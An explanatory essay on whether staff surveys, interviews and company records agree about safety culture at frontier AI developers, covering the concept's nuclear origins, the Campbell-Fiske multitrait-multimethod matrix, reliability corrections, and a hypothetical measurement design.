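# Do staff surveys, interviews and observed conduct agree about safety culture at AI companies?

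## What is safety culture, and why measure it in more than one way?

Safety culture is the shared beliefs, values and habits that shape how an organization treats danger. It affects whether staff report their mistakes, whether managers will delay a profitable project because of an unresolved hazard, and what happens to people who bring bad news. The idea developed in nuclear power and spread to aviation, chemical processing and the railways. Regulators and researchers now apply it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They can survey the staff, interview them, or examine the record of what the company has done. Each method gives only indirect evidence of the culture, so a finding about a company is more credible when the methods agree.

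Legislators have had to define "frontier developer" more exactly. California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained a model with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, with stricter rules for those whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year, according to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*. The law applies to a company once it starts such a training run, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The familiar frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and all four have also signed the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act.

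### Chernobyl and the definitions that followed

The term "safety culture" dates from the inquiry into the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), traced the disaster to the "human element" and concluded that formal procedures needed the support of a "nuclear safety culture". Investigators of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had already blamed management more than hardware. When INSAG revised its Chernobyl findings in 1992, it put more weight on the reactor's design. It still blamed a deficient safety culture, which it now found throughout the Soviet bodies that designed, operated and regulated reactors, in a passage quoted in *Much ado about safety culture* (2006).

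INSAG's first report left the meaning of "safety culture" open. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The group acknowledged that attitudes are intangible but said they have tangible effects, which an assessor can use to test the underlying attitudes. It offered 143 questions for this purpose, including whether the operator had a written safety policy and whether staff recognized that attitude to safety counts when the company chooses its managers.

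In *Safety Culture*, a 2002 survey of the field for a Nuclear Regulatory Commission advisory committee, J. N. Sorensen objected that INSAG had told assessors in great detail what to look for but not how to turn the answers into an overall judgement. He also pointed out that INSAG had assumed a link between good safety culture and safe operation. The assumption is plausible, but some other feature of well-run plants might explain why they operate safely.

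Many more definitions have appeared since. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, guidance from the British rail industry's safety body, lists several, including "the way we do things around here", and concludes that no universal definition exists. But most share a core idea, which Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, describe as the part of an organization's culture (its shared beliefs, values and attitudes) that helps to keep operations safe. A recent IAEA description, reported in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*, is very similar.

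Safety climate is narrower than safety culture and refers to how staff currently perceive the priority of safety. Most surveys measure climate, even when researchers label the result "culture". Morrow and colleagues describe three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. The surveys in those studies asked employees how much they thought their organization valued safety. Perceptions can change while habits stay the same. If a new chief executive gives a rousing talk about caution, survey answers may improve within a week, while the engineer who decides whether to stop a risky test keeps making that decision as before.

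### Surveys, interviews and records

The EU Code commits its signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture", which is roughly the same idea as safety culture. Its text, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, gives examples of what would indicate one, such as anonymous surveys finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and staff actively using the internal reporting channels. The first is testimony and the second is conduct, but the Code gives no rule for assessing a company where staff say they are comfortable raising concerns but do not use the channels.

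A staff survey puts the same questions to many people and turns their answers into scores. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI company employees, has built one with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which disclosure channels people know of. AIWI has promised a report and says it will not compare or rank the companies. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer.

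Staff may misreport in surveys, and those at AI companies have some reason to be guarded. One insider quoted in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Others may give overly positive answers out of loyalty or because they own shares. AIWI tries to prevent this by telling respondents that making their employer look better or worse will neither help nor hurt the company. Anonymity also makes it harder to check that respondents work where they say they do. For this, AIWI relies on its recruitment routes, on questions that only an insider could answer, and on spotting suspicious patterns in how people complete the form.

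An interviewer can follow up a vague answer and ask for an example. In a structured interview, the questions and the rule for scoring answers are fixed. Journalists do not interview AI company staff in this structured way, but their reporting gives an idea of what interviews can yield. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Several employees told her that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and a five-point questionnaire item would not have produced that answer. But an interviewer may misjudge whom to believe or how well two dozen sources represent the rest, and readers cannot tell how many employees Mills means by "many". A fixed scoring rule leaves less room for such errors but does not eliminate them, because someone still has to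 judge whether a fluent answer describes a habit or was rehearsed.

The remaining method looks at behavioral indicators, which are recorded acts of the organization or its staff rather than their opinions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) of a recent model to allow for more security. Such a delay costs money, so it is better evidence than a statement of values. But the company itself reported the delay, and outsiders cannot see how long it lasted or whether the model would have been ready anyway.

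Records are often incomplete. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed what eight developers had published. It found no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta mentioned neither an internal channel for reporting concerns nor protection against retaliation. A company may well have a channel that its framework leaves out, so the omission is weak evidence that the company lacks one.

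A published policy also records what a company has promised to do, which it may not have done. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI's framework 50 percent for risk culture, partly because the framework mentions surveying employees. The passage it quotes is about employees' forecasts of AI progress, such as future benchmark results. Those forecasts would not show whether employees feel able to object to a launch.

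Even a complete record can be ambiguous. AIWI counted sixteen cases in twelve months in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. That could mean that staff have given up on their employers' own channels, or that these companies employ an unusual number of people who care enough about safety to take a risk over it. Similarly, Morrow and colleagues suggest that a sharp rise in workers' complaints to nuclear regulators may mean that workers have lost confidence in their plant's internal system. The EU Code, by contrast, treats frequent use of internal channels as a sign of health. The same number of concerns can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on whether staff raised them internally or externally.

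### Why later accidents cannot settle the question

Ordinary workplace injuries are common enough that researchers can test any of these methods by scoring a set of companies and checking whether the low scorers later have more accidents. They can't do this for catastrophes, the outcome that worries people about frontier AI, because there has been no series of AI catastrophes to compare the scores with.

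A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence that a company is careful. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a careless company has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.1 percent chance, and that an observer follows five companies for ten years. The chance of seeing no catastrophe is about 60 percent if all five are careless and about 95 percent if all five are careful. A decade without catastrophe is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the companies are careful. The physicist Richard Feynman made the same point about the Challenger space shuttle, in a passage that *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) applies to AI. He argued that the absence of a catastrophe so far was no guarantee about the next time, unless engineers completely understood the danger.

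Nuclear power has the same problem. Accidents are so rare, Morrow and colleagues explain, that regulators and operators track lesser events such as unplanned shutdowns, inspection findings and human errors. Similar tracking may become possible for AI. Under the EU Code, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. The Code also defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not, and asks companies to include relevant near-miss data when they report serious incidents.

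Small incidents may have different causes from catastrophes, so they may be a poor stand-in for them. Safety culture also affects how much staff report, so the company with the most reported near misses may be the one that looks hardest for them.

Researchers instead offer agreement between methods as partial evidence. Surveys, interviews and records have different weaknesses, so if all three rank the companies similarly, no single weakness easily explains the ranking. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske formalized this reasoning in 1959 with the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table for checking whether different methods agree about the same attribute and still distinguish it from other attributes.

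### Correlation, reliability and construct validity

Researchers usually measure how far two methods agree by computing a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means that one score rises with the other along a perfect straight line, 0 means that the scores have no straight-line relationship, and −1 means that one falls along a perfect straight line as the other rises.

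A small example, again with invented numbers, shows how to calculate a correlation. Three companies score 2, 3 and 4 on a staff survey and 1, 3 and 2 in interviews. The survey average is 3, so the survey scores differ from it by −1, 0 and 1. The interview average is 2, so the interview scores differ from it by −1, 1 and 0. Multiplying each company's two differences and adding the products gives 1. Squaring the differences and adding them within each set gives 2 for the survey and 2 for the interviews. The correlation is 1 divided by the square root of 2 × 2, or 0.5.

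Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two sets of scores share, here 25 percent. Real correlations in this field tend to be modest. In the meta-analyses that Morrow and colleagues review, better survey scores went with fewer accidents and injuries, at correlations between −0.22 and −0.39. Squared, that is 5 to 15 percent of the variation, so survey scores did not account for most of the difference between sites with many injuries and sites with few.

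A measure is reliable if it gives about the same result when someone repeats it and the thing measured has not changed, or when two raters score the same interview separately. A reliable measure can still be inaccurate, like a bathroom scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy.

A measure also needs construct validity, which means that its scores reflect the abstract attribute they are meant to reflect. Someone can check a weighing scale by putting a known weight on it, but researchers have no comparable standard for safety culture, because nobody can observe it directly. They have to build the case for a measure gradually, by checking that it relates to other measures as their theory of safety culture predicts, and one encouraging correlation is not enough.

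The main difficulty is that two measures can agree because both are right or because they share an error. Two scales of the same make might both add four kilograms to everyone's weight. Their readings would match, and the constant error wouldn't change the ranking of people by weight or any correlation. Errors that differ from one company to the next are more damaging. Suppose that staff at one developer have far more to lose by speaking frankly than staff at another. Their survey answers and interviews will both make the company look better than it is, so the two methods will agree even though both are wrong.

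The meta-analyses may contain an example of this. Survey scores for safety culture correlated with accidents and injuries at no more than 0.39 in absolute value, but with employees' reports of their own safe behavior at 0.43 to 0.61. The difference could arise because behavior is more closely tied to culture than injuries are, since injuries also depend on luck and other factors. It could also arise because people who tend to answer positively rated both their employer and themselves favorably. The correlations alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

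## How does the multitrait-multimethod matrix work?

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several attributes, each by several methods, and comparing how well the different pairs of scores agree. These comparisons might show whether two measures agree because of a shared error, which a single correlation cannot show.

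Campbell and Fiske called the attributes that tests measure traits, and they treated every test as a "trait-method unit" because a score depends partly on the trait and partly on the procedure used to measure it. For example, an engineer's answers to a questionnaire about raising concerns depend on how willing she is to raise them, but also on how readily she agrees with any statement. That readiness would also affect her answers to a questionnaire about her workload, so scores on the two questionnaires could correlate even if the traits were unrelated. Researchers call this shared method variance, meaning variation that scores have in common because they come from the same method. What counts as method depends on the purpose of the study, so a psychologist studying conformity would treat readiness to agree as the trait.

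To separate the two influences, a researcher needs at least two traits and two methods. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike pointed out that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voices. He thought it absurd that the two qualities could be so closely related, so he concluded that the raters' general impression of a teacher had influenced both ratings. Campbell and Fiske wanted firmer evidence than common sense. Ratings alone can't rule out that intelligent teachers really do have better voices. An intelligence test would add a second method. If voice ratings correlated strongly with rated intelligence but hardly at all with tested intelligence, the raters' general impression would be the likelier explanation.

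The matrix needs at least two traits and two methods. If a survey and an interview agree about willingness to raise concerns, both may be measuring how much people like their employer. To find out, the researcher has to measure liking for the employer too.

The methods also need to differ, but the difference is a matter of degree. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. Giving people the same questionnaire twice in a day tests its reliability. Comparing their answers to the two halves of the questionnaire is slightly closer to a test of validity, because the questions differ. Comparing their answers with a colleague's observations is much closer. By this standard,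 a high correlation between two similarly worded staff surveys is mostly evidence of reliability.

### A matrix with invented numbers

Campbell and Fiske illustrated the method with made-up correlations for three traits, which they called A, B and C, each measured by three methods. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gives the same numbers a setting. The traits become sixth-grade students' self-esteem, their self-disclosure (how readily they talk about themselves) and their locus of control (how far they believe that they control what happens to them). The methods are a questionnaire, teachers' ratings and parents' ratings. This part of the matrix covers the questionnaire (Q) and the teachers (T):

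| | Esteem, Q | Disclosure, Q | Control, Q | Esteem, T | Disclosure, T | Control, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Esteem, Q** | (0.89) | | | | | |
| **Disclosure, Q** | 0.51 | (0.89) | | | | |
| **Control, Q** | 0.38 | 0.37 | (0.76) | | | |
| **Esteem, T** | **0.57** | 0.22 | 0.09 | (0.93) | | |
| **Disclosure, T** | 0.22 | **0.57** | 0.10 | 0.68 | (0.94) | |
| **Control, T** | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.46** | 0.59 | 0.58 | (0.84) |

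The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, and they form the reliability diagonal. The bold numbers form the validity diagonal, where each entry is the correlation between the questionnaire's measure of a trait and teachers' ratings of the same trait.

The remaining numbers are correlations between different traits. Those within a single method form a "heterotrait-monomethod" triangle, which contains 0.51, 0.38 and 0.37 for the questionnaire and 0.68, 0.59 and 0.58 for the teachers. The six entries on either side of the validity diagonal, from 0.09 to 0.22, share neither trait nor method and form the "heterotrait-heteromethod" triangles. They serve as a baseline for the rest because they show how much two scores correlate when they apparently have nothing in common.

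### The four criteria

Campbell and Fiske judge such a table by four criteria. First, the entries on the validity diagonal should be clearly different from zero and large enough to justify further study. Such entries are evidence of convergent validity, which means that different methods agree about the same trait. The validities here, 0.57, 0.57 and 0.46, meet the criterion comfortably, although the paper sets no numerical threshold.

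The other criteria concern discriminant validity, evidence that measures of different traits can be told apart. Each validity coefficient should exceed the correlations in its row and column between measures that share neither trait nor method. For self-esteem, 0.57 should exceed 0.22, 0.09, 0.22 and 0.11, and it does. If one of those had been 0.70, the questionnaire's self-esteem score might have predicted teachers' ratings of self-disclosure better than their ratings of self-esteem, which would cast doubt on whether it measured self-esteem. Campbell and Fiske remarked that this requirement seems too obvious to state, yet published measures often failed it.

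Their classic example of failure was a test of social intelligence, which Robert Thorndike examined in 1936 alongside a test of general mental alertness. Three parts of the social intelligence test, each using a different kind of task, correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. They correlated at 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of the mental alertness test that used other kinds of task. The data were therefore no evidence that social intelligence was a separate trait.

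A more demanding criterion is that a measure should agree better with a different measure of the same trait than with measures of other traits by the same method. The self-esteem questionnaire meets this criterion because it correlates 0.57 with teachers' ratings of self-esteem, but only 0.51 and 0.38 with the questionnaires on the other two traits. The teachers' self-esteem ratings fail it because they correlate more strongly with the same teachers' ratings of self-disclosure (0.68) than with the self-esteem questionnaire (0.57).

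The same table roughly shows how much the method contributes. Self-esteem and self-disclosure correlate 0.51 when both scores come from the questionnaire and 0.22 when one comes from the questionnaire and the other from teachers. The traits are the same, so Campbell and Fiske took the difference as a sign of method variance, provided that the measures are about equally reliable. The correlation is 0.68 when both scores come from teachers, which suggests a larger method effect for teacher ratings.

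The last criterion is that the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods produce the scores. Self-esteem and self-disclosure are the most closely related pair in every triangle of the table, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.68 within a single method and 0.22 in both triangles across methods. If a different pair had been the closest in the teachers' ratings, that would have suggested that teachers and students understood the traits differently.

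There is no standard rule for scoring a matrix that meets only some of the criteria. Trochim compares interpreting a matrix to a physician's reading of an X-ray, and accepts that competent researchers can reach different conclusions from the same table. Campbell and Fiske offered no summary statistic because they wanted researchers to use the matrix to find out which measures needed improvement. Statisticians have since developed factor models for such data, and *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns the criteria into formal tests.

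### How real measures performed

Campbell and Fiske reviewed the matrices they could find in published research, and most looked worse than their invented one. A "conspicuously unsuccessful" case came from Campbell's own research, in which submarine officers and their subordinates both rated the officers' leadership behavior on 11 variables. Only "recognition behavior" had a validity higher than all the correlations that shared neither trait nor method, and that validity was just 0.29. None of the 11 had a validity higher than the correlations between different traits rated by the same people. An officer's rating of himself on one aspect of leadership did little to predict how his subordinates rated him on it.

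This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to learn about a company's safety culture by asking its managers, but it doesn't show whose ratings were wrong. The officers may have rated themselves too favorably, the subordinates may have rated how much they liked their officer, or both may have happened.

In another case, a researcher with only one method could have reached the wrong conclusion. Burwen and Campbell measured 57 people's attitudes toward their father, their boss and their peers, using an interview and a checklist of descriptive traits. One hypothesis was that people have a general attitude toward authority, which covers both father and boss. In the interview, attitudes to father and boss correlated 0.64, which on its own would seem to support the hypothesis. But attitudes to peers, who have no such authority, correlated 0.65 with attitudes to the father and 0.76 with attitudes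 to the boss, so the interview scores were correlated for some reason that was not specific to authority.

The checklist made matters worse for the hypothesis, since attitudes to father and boss correlated only 0.23 on it. The two methods also disagreed about the individual attitudes:

| Attitude toward | Interview with checklist, same attitude | Highest correlation sharing neither attitude nor method | Reliability of checklist |
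|---|---|---|---|
| Father | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Boss | −0.10 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Peers | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

Only the attitude toward the father passed the comparison. The evidence for peers was weak, since a correlation of 0.23 among 57 people could arise by chance. The interview and the checklist did not agree on attitudes toward the boss. People who spoke well of their boss in the interview were, if anything, slightly less likely to describe him favorably on the checklist.

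Campbell and Fiske then found better data in an assessment of 124 first-year clinical psychology students. The students rated themselves on 22 traits, and the assessment staff and three teammates who had lived with them for six days rated them too. On assertiveness, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated 0.46. Staff and teammates agreed more closely, at 0.71, but the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before giving their own. Thirteen of the 22 traits had validities well above the baseline in all three pairings of raters. Campbell and Fiske thought this typical of the best that personality ratings could then achieve. Yet the students' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated slightly more with their teammates' ratings of how talkative they were, at 0.48, than with their teammates' ratings of assertiveness.

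A validity of 0.4 or 0.5 was therefore a good result for human raters who knew each other well. A correlation of 0.9 between a survey and an interview about safety culture would be far higher than these methods usually produce.

### Correcting for unreliability

The checklist's low reliabilities make the results on fathers and bosses harder to interpret. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people or organizations measured. The rest comes from random error, which pulls the correlation between methods toward zero, so two methods may seem to disagree about a trait when one of them is merely noisy. Campbell and Fiske warned that an unreliable measure can also make the method variance in another measure look larger than it is.

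In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for correcting for this effect. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, as *The assumption of a reliable instrument and other pitfalls to avoid* (Nimon, Zientek and Henson, 2012) explains. As an invented example, suppose survey and interview scores correlate 0.40, and the survey has a reliability of 0.90 and the interview 0.60. The square root of 0.90 × 0.60 is about 0.735, so the corrected correlation is 0.40 divided by 0.735, or about 0.54. This is an estimate of how strongly the two would correlate if neither contained random error.

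Even if the survey and the interview measured exactly the same thing, their random errors would normally limit the observed correlation to about 0.73. A correlation of 0.40 should therefore be compared with 0.73 rather than with 1.

In the invented matrix about students, locus of control has a lower validity than self-esteem, 0.46 against 0.57. Its measures are also less reliable. Correcting for unreliability raises the validities to 0.58 and 0.63, so unreliability accounts for about half the gap.

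The correction makes a bigger difference to the attitudes toward fathers. The checklist's reliability was 0.24, so its correlation with the interview could be at most 0.49, even if the interview were perfectly reliable. The observed correlation was 0.40, which rises to 0.82 when corrected for the checklist alone. This suggests that the two methods agreed well about fathers and that the checklist was a noisy measure. The correction can't produce agreement about the boss, because dividing the correlation of −0.10 by a positive number leaves it negative.

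But the 0.82 is sensitive to small errors in the checklist's low reliability. If the true reliability were 0.15, the same calculation would give 1.03, which is impossible for a correlation. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, simulated laboratory tests with realistic amounts of noise and a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about a tenth were above 1. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, compared two scores for how hard an image is for a neural network to learn, within each of 100 classes of images. The standard correction produced correlations above 1 or below −1 in 70 of the classes. Li and Ni's remedy is to correct only when both reliabilities are convincingly above zero, and otherwise to leave the correlation uncorrected.

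A corrected correlation of 0.70 looks credible even if the reliabilities behind it are guesses, whereas one above 1 is clearly wrong. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) shows that a common way to calculate the margin of error treats the reliabilities as exactly known. In one example, with 100 people and reliabilities of 0.50, this gives a range of 0.95 to 1 for the corrected correlation. Allowing for uncertainty in the reliabilities widens the range to between 0.84 and 1.

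The correction also depends on which kind of reliability the researcher uses. Two raters who score the same recorded interview may agree almost perfectly, but their agreement doesn't show whether the employee would have given the same answers on another day. If the answers vary from day to day, a researcher who uses the raters' agreement as the interview's reliability will correct too little for measurement error.

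Errors shared by the two measures are a more serious problem. Spearman's formula assumes that the errors in one measure are unrelated to the errors in the other. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) shows mathematically that errors that rise and fall together push the observed correlation up. Suppose that two traits are unrelated, and that in each measure half the variation comes from the trait, a quarter from independent noise and a quarter from an error that both measures share. By the paper's formula, the measures will have a spurious correlation of 0.25.

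The correction then makes things worse, because dividing by a number below 1 moves a correlation further from zero. In an example from Nimon and colleagues, the true correlation is 0.50 and both reliabilities are 0.80. Related errors raise the observed correlation to 0.58, and the correction raises it to 0.73. They also found the problem in actual exam results. In 13 American states, average SAT reading and writing scores for 2011 correlated 0.90, close to the 0.91 between the states' longer-run averages, which they treated as the true scores. The formula raised the 0.90 to 1.33, above the maximum possible correlation of 1.

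In a study of safety culture, the correction is useful when the two methods have unrelated errors, but misleading when the same thing distorts both. A researcher who corrects the correlation between a survey and an interview should therefore also report the original figure and explain why the errors are likely to be independent. The errors are not independent if employees were afraid to speak frankly in both.

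### Relative and absolute validity

Campbell and Fiske's own matrix shows why a high correlation between methods can mislead, even without any correction. Teachers' and parents' ratings of self-esteem correlate at 0.67, compared with 0.57 for the questionnaire and teachers' ratings. The higher correlation is not necessarily better evidence, because teachers' and parents' ratings of *different* traits also correlate at 0.32 to 0.43, compared with only 0.09 to 0.22 for the questionnaire and teachers' ratings. Something other than the individual traits seems to raise every correlation between teachers and parents, perhaps because both are adults judging whether a child is doing well.

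The margin by which a validity exceeds its baseline is more useful than the validity alone. For self-esteem, the four comparison correlations average 0.38 between teachers and parents and 0.16 between questionnaire and teachers. The margins are therefore about 0.29 and 0.41, so the questionnaire and teachers have the larger margin despite their lower validity. Campbell and Fiske considered the margins in the two parts of the matrix comparable, and argued that researchers can still judge relative validity when methods overlap. They used "relative validity" to mean evidence that two measures share something specific to a trait, beyond what they share because of method.

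A researcher could take a validity at face value only if the traits were unrelated and the methods were independent. The baseline correlations would then be zero. But a baseline of zero would not prove that the conditions hold, because a negative relationship between the traits could cancel out a positive one between the methods.

The margin can also mislead if an error affects one trait in both methods. For example, some companies might coach their staff on how to answer questions about raising concerns, but not about workload or training. The coaching would improve those companies' scores for raising concerns in both surveys and interviews, without changing their other scores. The validity for raising concerns would rise while its baseline stayed the same, so the measure could pass all four criteria because of the coaching.

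A matrix also cannot show that a trait is distinct from every other trait. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that a researcher can only show that a measure of one trait overlaps little with measures of the other traits in the matrix. For example, willingness to raise concerns might be easy to distinguish from workload but hard to distinguish from general morale, and a matrix without morale would not show this.

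Correlations also don't measure how high the scores are. If three companies score 6, 7 and 8 out of 10 in a survey and 2, 3 and 4 in interviews, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though all three look fairly good in the survey and poor in the interviews. Marsh and colleagues note that later researchers added a check on whether average scores match across methods. That would catch this discrepancy, but not an error that raises both averages equally. A matrix might therefore support the claim that staff at one company raise concerns more readily than staff at another, but it could not show that either group raises them readily enough.

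## What would the matrix contain for an AI company?

A matrix for frontier developers should cover traits that affect catastrophic risk and that a survey, an interview and a company's records can each measure. Three candidates are willingness to raise concerns, priority of safety over release speed, and response to warnings. The design below is an illustration with hypothetical numbers, and nobody has used it at an AI company.

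All three methods have to measure the same thing, so each trait needs a definition:

- Willingness to raise concerns is how readily staff tell someone with authority when they think a model poses a catastrophic risk.
- Priority of safety over release speed is how readily the company delays a release to settle an open question about catastrophic risk.
- Response to warnings is how promptly the company investigates a reported concern about catastrophic risk and decides what to do about it.

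Every cell covers the same twelve months, and every count is limited to catastrophic risk, which here means a chance that a model will help cause mass deaths or escape human control.

| Trait | Survey statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Interview question and scoring | Behavioral indicator (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to raise concerns | "I was ready to tell someone with authority if I thought a model posed a catastrophic risk." | "Tell me about the last time you worried about a catastrophic risk here. What did you do?" 1 = told nobody with authority; 3 = told a manager once, then let it drop; 5 = pursued it until someone with authority gave an answer | Concerns that staff raised internally under their own names ÷ all concerns that staff raised internally |
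| Priority of safety over release speed | "The company was ready to delay a release to settle an open question about catastrophic risk." | "Describe the last release that had an open question about catastrophic risk near its planned date. What happened?" 1 = went out on time with no change; 3 = went out on time with restrictions; 5 = waited until the company had settled the question | Releases that the company postponed to settle such a question ÷ releases with such a question open a week before the planned date |
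| Response to warnings | "When staff reported a concern about catastrophic risk, the company dealt with it promptly." | "Think of a concern about catastrophic risk that someone on your team reported. What happened next?" 1 = nobody replied; 3 = someone looked into it but gave no decision; 5 = someone investigated, decided within weeks and explained why | Concerns on which the company recorded a decision, with reasons, within 30 days ÷ all concerns it received |

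The interviews use a behaviorally anchored rating scale, on which examples of conduct define scores of 1, 3 and 5, and answers that fall in between get a 2 or 4. Without the examples, one interviewer might give a 5 for a confident answer and another for a detailed one. An interviewee who never had such a worry gets no score on the first question, because giving them a 1 would equate having no worries with keeping quiet about them. Similarly, a company with no open questions before any release gets no score on the second indicator.

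Several of these cells borrow from nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s sample interview questions for inspectors include a request for an example from the past year of a manager stopping or delaying work over a nuclear safety issue. Such a request is harder to answer with a slogan than a question about values is. The indicators for concerns come from the NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005), which suggests tracking the percentage of concerns raised anonymously, and the backlog and age of concerns. It also cautions that no single indicator is enough to identify a weakness.

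The indicators in the table support that caution. If frightened employees say nothing, the only concerns on record will come from people brave enough to sign their names, and the company will get the maximum score of 1 for willingness to raise concerns. The NRC also suggests comparing the number of complaints that reach the regulator with the number that staff raise internally. That would include some of the people who distrust the internal channels. But staff may go to a regulator because their managers ignored them, so the comparison would mix willingness to raise concerns with response to warnings, which the matrix is supposed to keep separate.

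The release indicator measures its trait more directly but relies on few events. If a company had four releases with open questions in a year, one decision would change its score by 0.25. A company could also raise its score for response to warnings by closing every concern on day 29 with a token explanation. A reviewer would have to read a sample of the decisions to detect this.

### Matching the cells

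Even a well-written survey question can make a cell useless if it covers something different from the other methods. Suppose the survey statement on release speed were "Safety is a high priority at this company". Employees of a company with strict privacy reviews and good filters against abusive content might agree, and their answers might average 4.6 out of 5. In the same year, the company had four releases with an open question about catastrophic risk and postponed none of them, so it scores 0 on the indicator.

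Staff may have been thinking about privacy and content filters when they answered, and the company was careful about those. The survey and the record measured different traits, so the gap between them isn't evidence that either was wrong, or that staff were naive or covering for their employer. Researchers need to ask a new question for this cell before they can learn anything from it.

"Safety" can also be ambiguous at a nuclear power plant, where it might mean hard hats and ladders, so most of the NRC's sample questions on the subject specify "nuclear safety". The EU's Code of Practice refers to "systemic risks" and requires companies always to assess four of them. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. A survey about all four would still match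 poorly with records about only mass deaths and loss of control, because staff might be willing to complain about manipulative chatbots but afraid to complain about biological weapons.

The methods must also cover the same people. If the survey goes to everyone, including sales and legal staff, while nearly all the recorded concerns come from the group that trains the models, the scores describe different groups of staff. Comparing teams is often better than comparing whole companies, provided the records show which team each concern came from.

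Timing can cause a similar mismatch. A company might introduce a new reporting channel in September and run its survey in December. Employees will probably answer with the new channel in mind, even if they are told to consider the whole year. But two thirds of the year's records will predate the channel. Splitting the records at September would show whether timing had caused the mismatch.

Researchers also need to fix the scoring before they see any results. The 30-day limit for response to warnings is arbitrary, and 60 days would be just as easy to defend. In this made-up example, the choice decides the finding:

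| Company | Survey score | Decisions within 30 days | Decisions within 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| C | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The survey and the records correlate at −0.33 with a 30-day limit and at exactly 1 with a 60-day limit. A researcher who tried both could report perfect agreement without making up any data. The difference is unusually large because only three companies are compared, but there are few frontier developers to study. Publishing the limit, the anchors and the rules for missing scores in advance would prevent researchers from choosing them after seeing the results.

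The one remaining mismatch in the table is that the survey statement on raising concerns covers what people were ready to do, while the interview question covers what they did. People may overestimate their readiness to speak up, and employees who never had a concern can answer the survey but get no interview score. A survey question about actual concerns would match better, but in a small team very few people might be able to answer it.

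### A contrast trait

A fourth trait, general satisfaction with the employer, would help show whether the other measures are about safety. The survey could include the statement "I was satisfied with this company as an employer", the interviewer could ask what the employee would tell a friend who had an offer from the company, and the record could provide the share of staff who did not resign during the year.

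If the survey and interview scores for willingness to raise concerns correlated as strongly with job satisfaction as with each other, they might reflect only how much people like working at the company. Satisfaction is a useful contrast because pay, colleagues and interesting work can make it high even at a company that is careless about safety. But people may also like a company more when it listens to them, so a high correlation with satisfaction would cast doubt on the measure without proving that it had failed.

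The NRC deals with the same problem by telling its inspectors to generally disregard evidence of low morale or low job satisfaction, unless it contributes significantly to a weakness in safety culture. Inspectors have to use their judgement to separate satisfaction from safety culture, whereas a matrix that included satisfaction would let a researcher check whether the separation had worked. Adding satisfaction raises the number of measures from nine to twelve and the number of correlations from 36 to 66, of which 12 compare the same trait across two methods.

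### Who should supply each score

If the same employees answered the survey and sat for the interviews, some of the agreement would come from their wish to be consistent. Someone who has just ticked "strongly agree" about speaking up is unlikely to tell an interviewer about the time she kept quiet. A researcher can avoid this by splitting each team at random, surveying one part and interviewing the other. The researcher would then correlate averages for teams or companies, which gives many fewer scores than in Campbell and Fiske's examples, most of which compared individuals.

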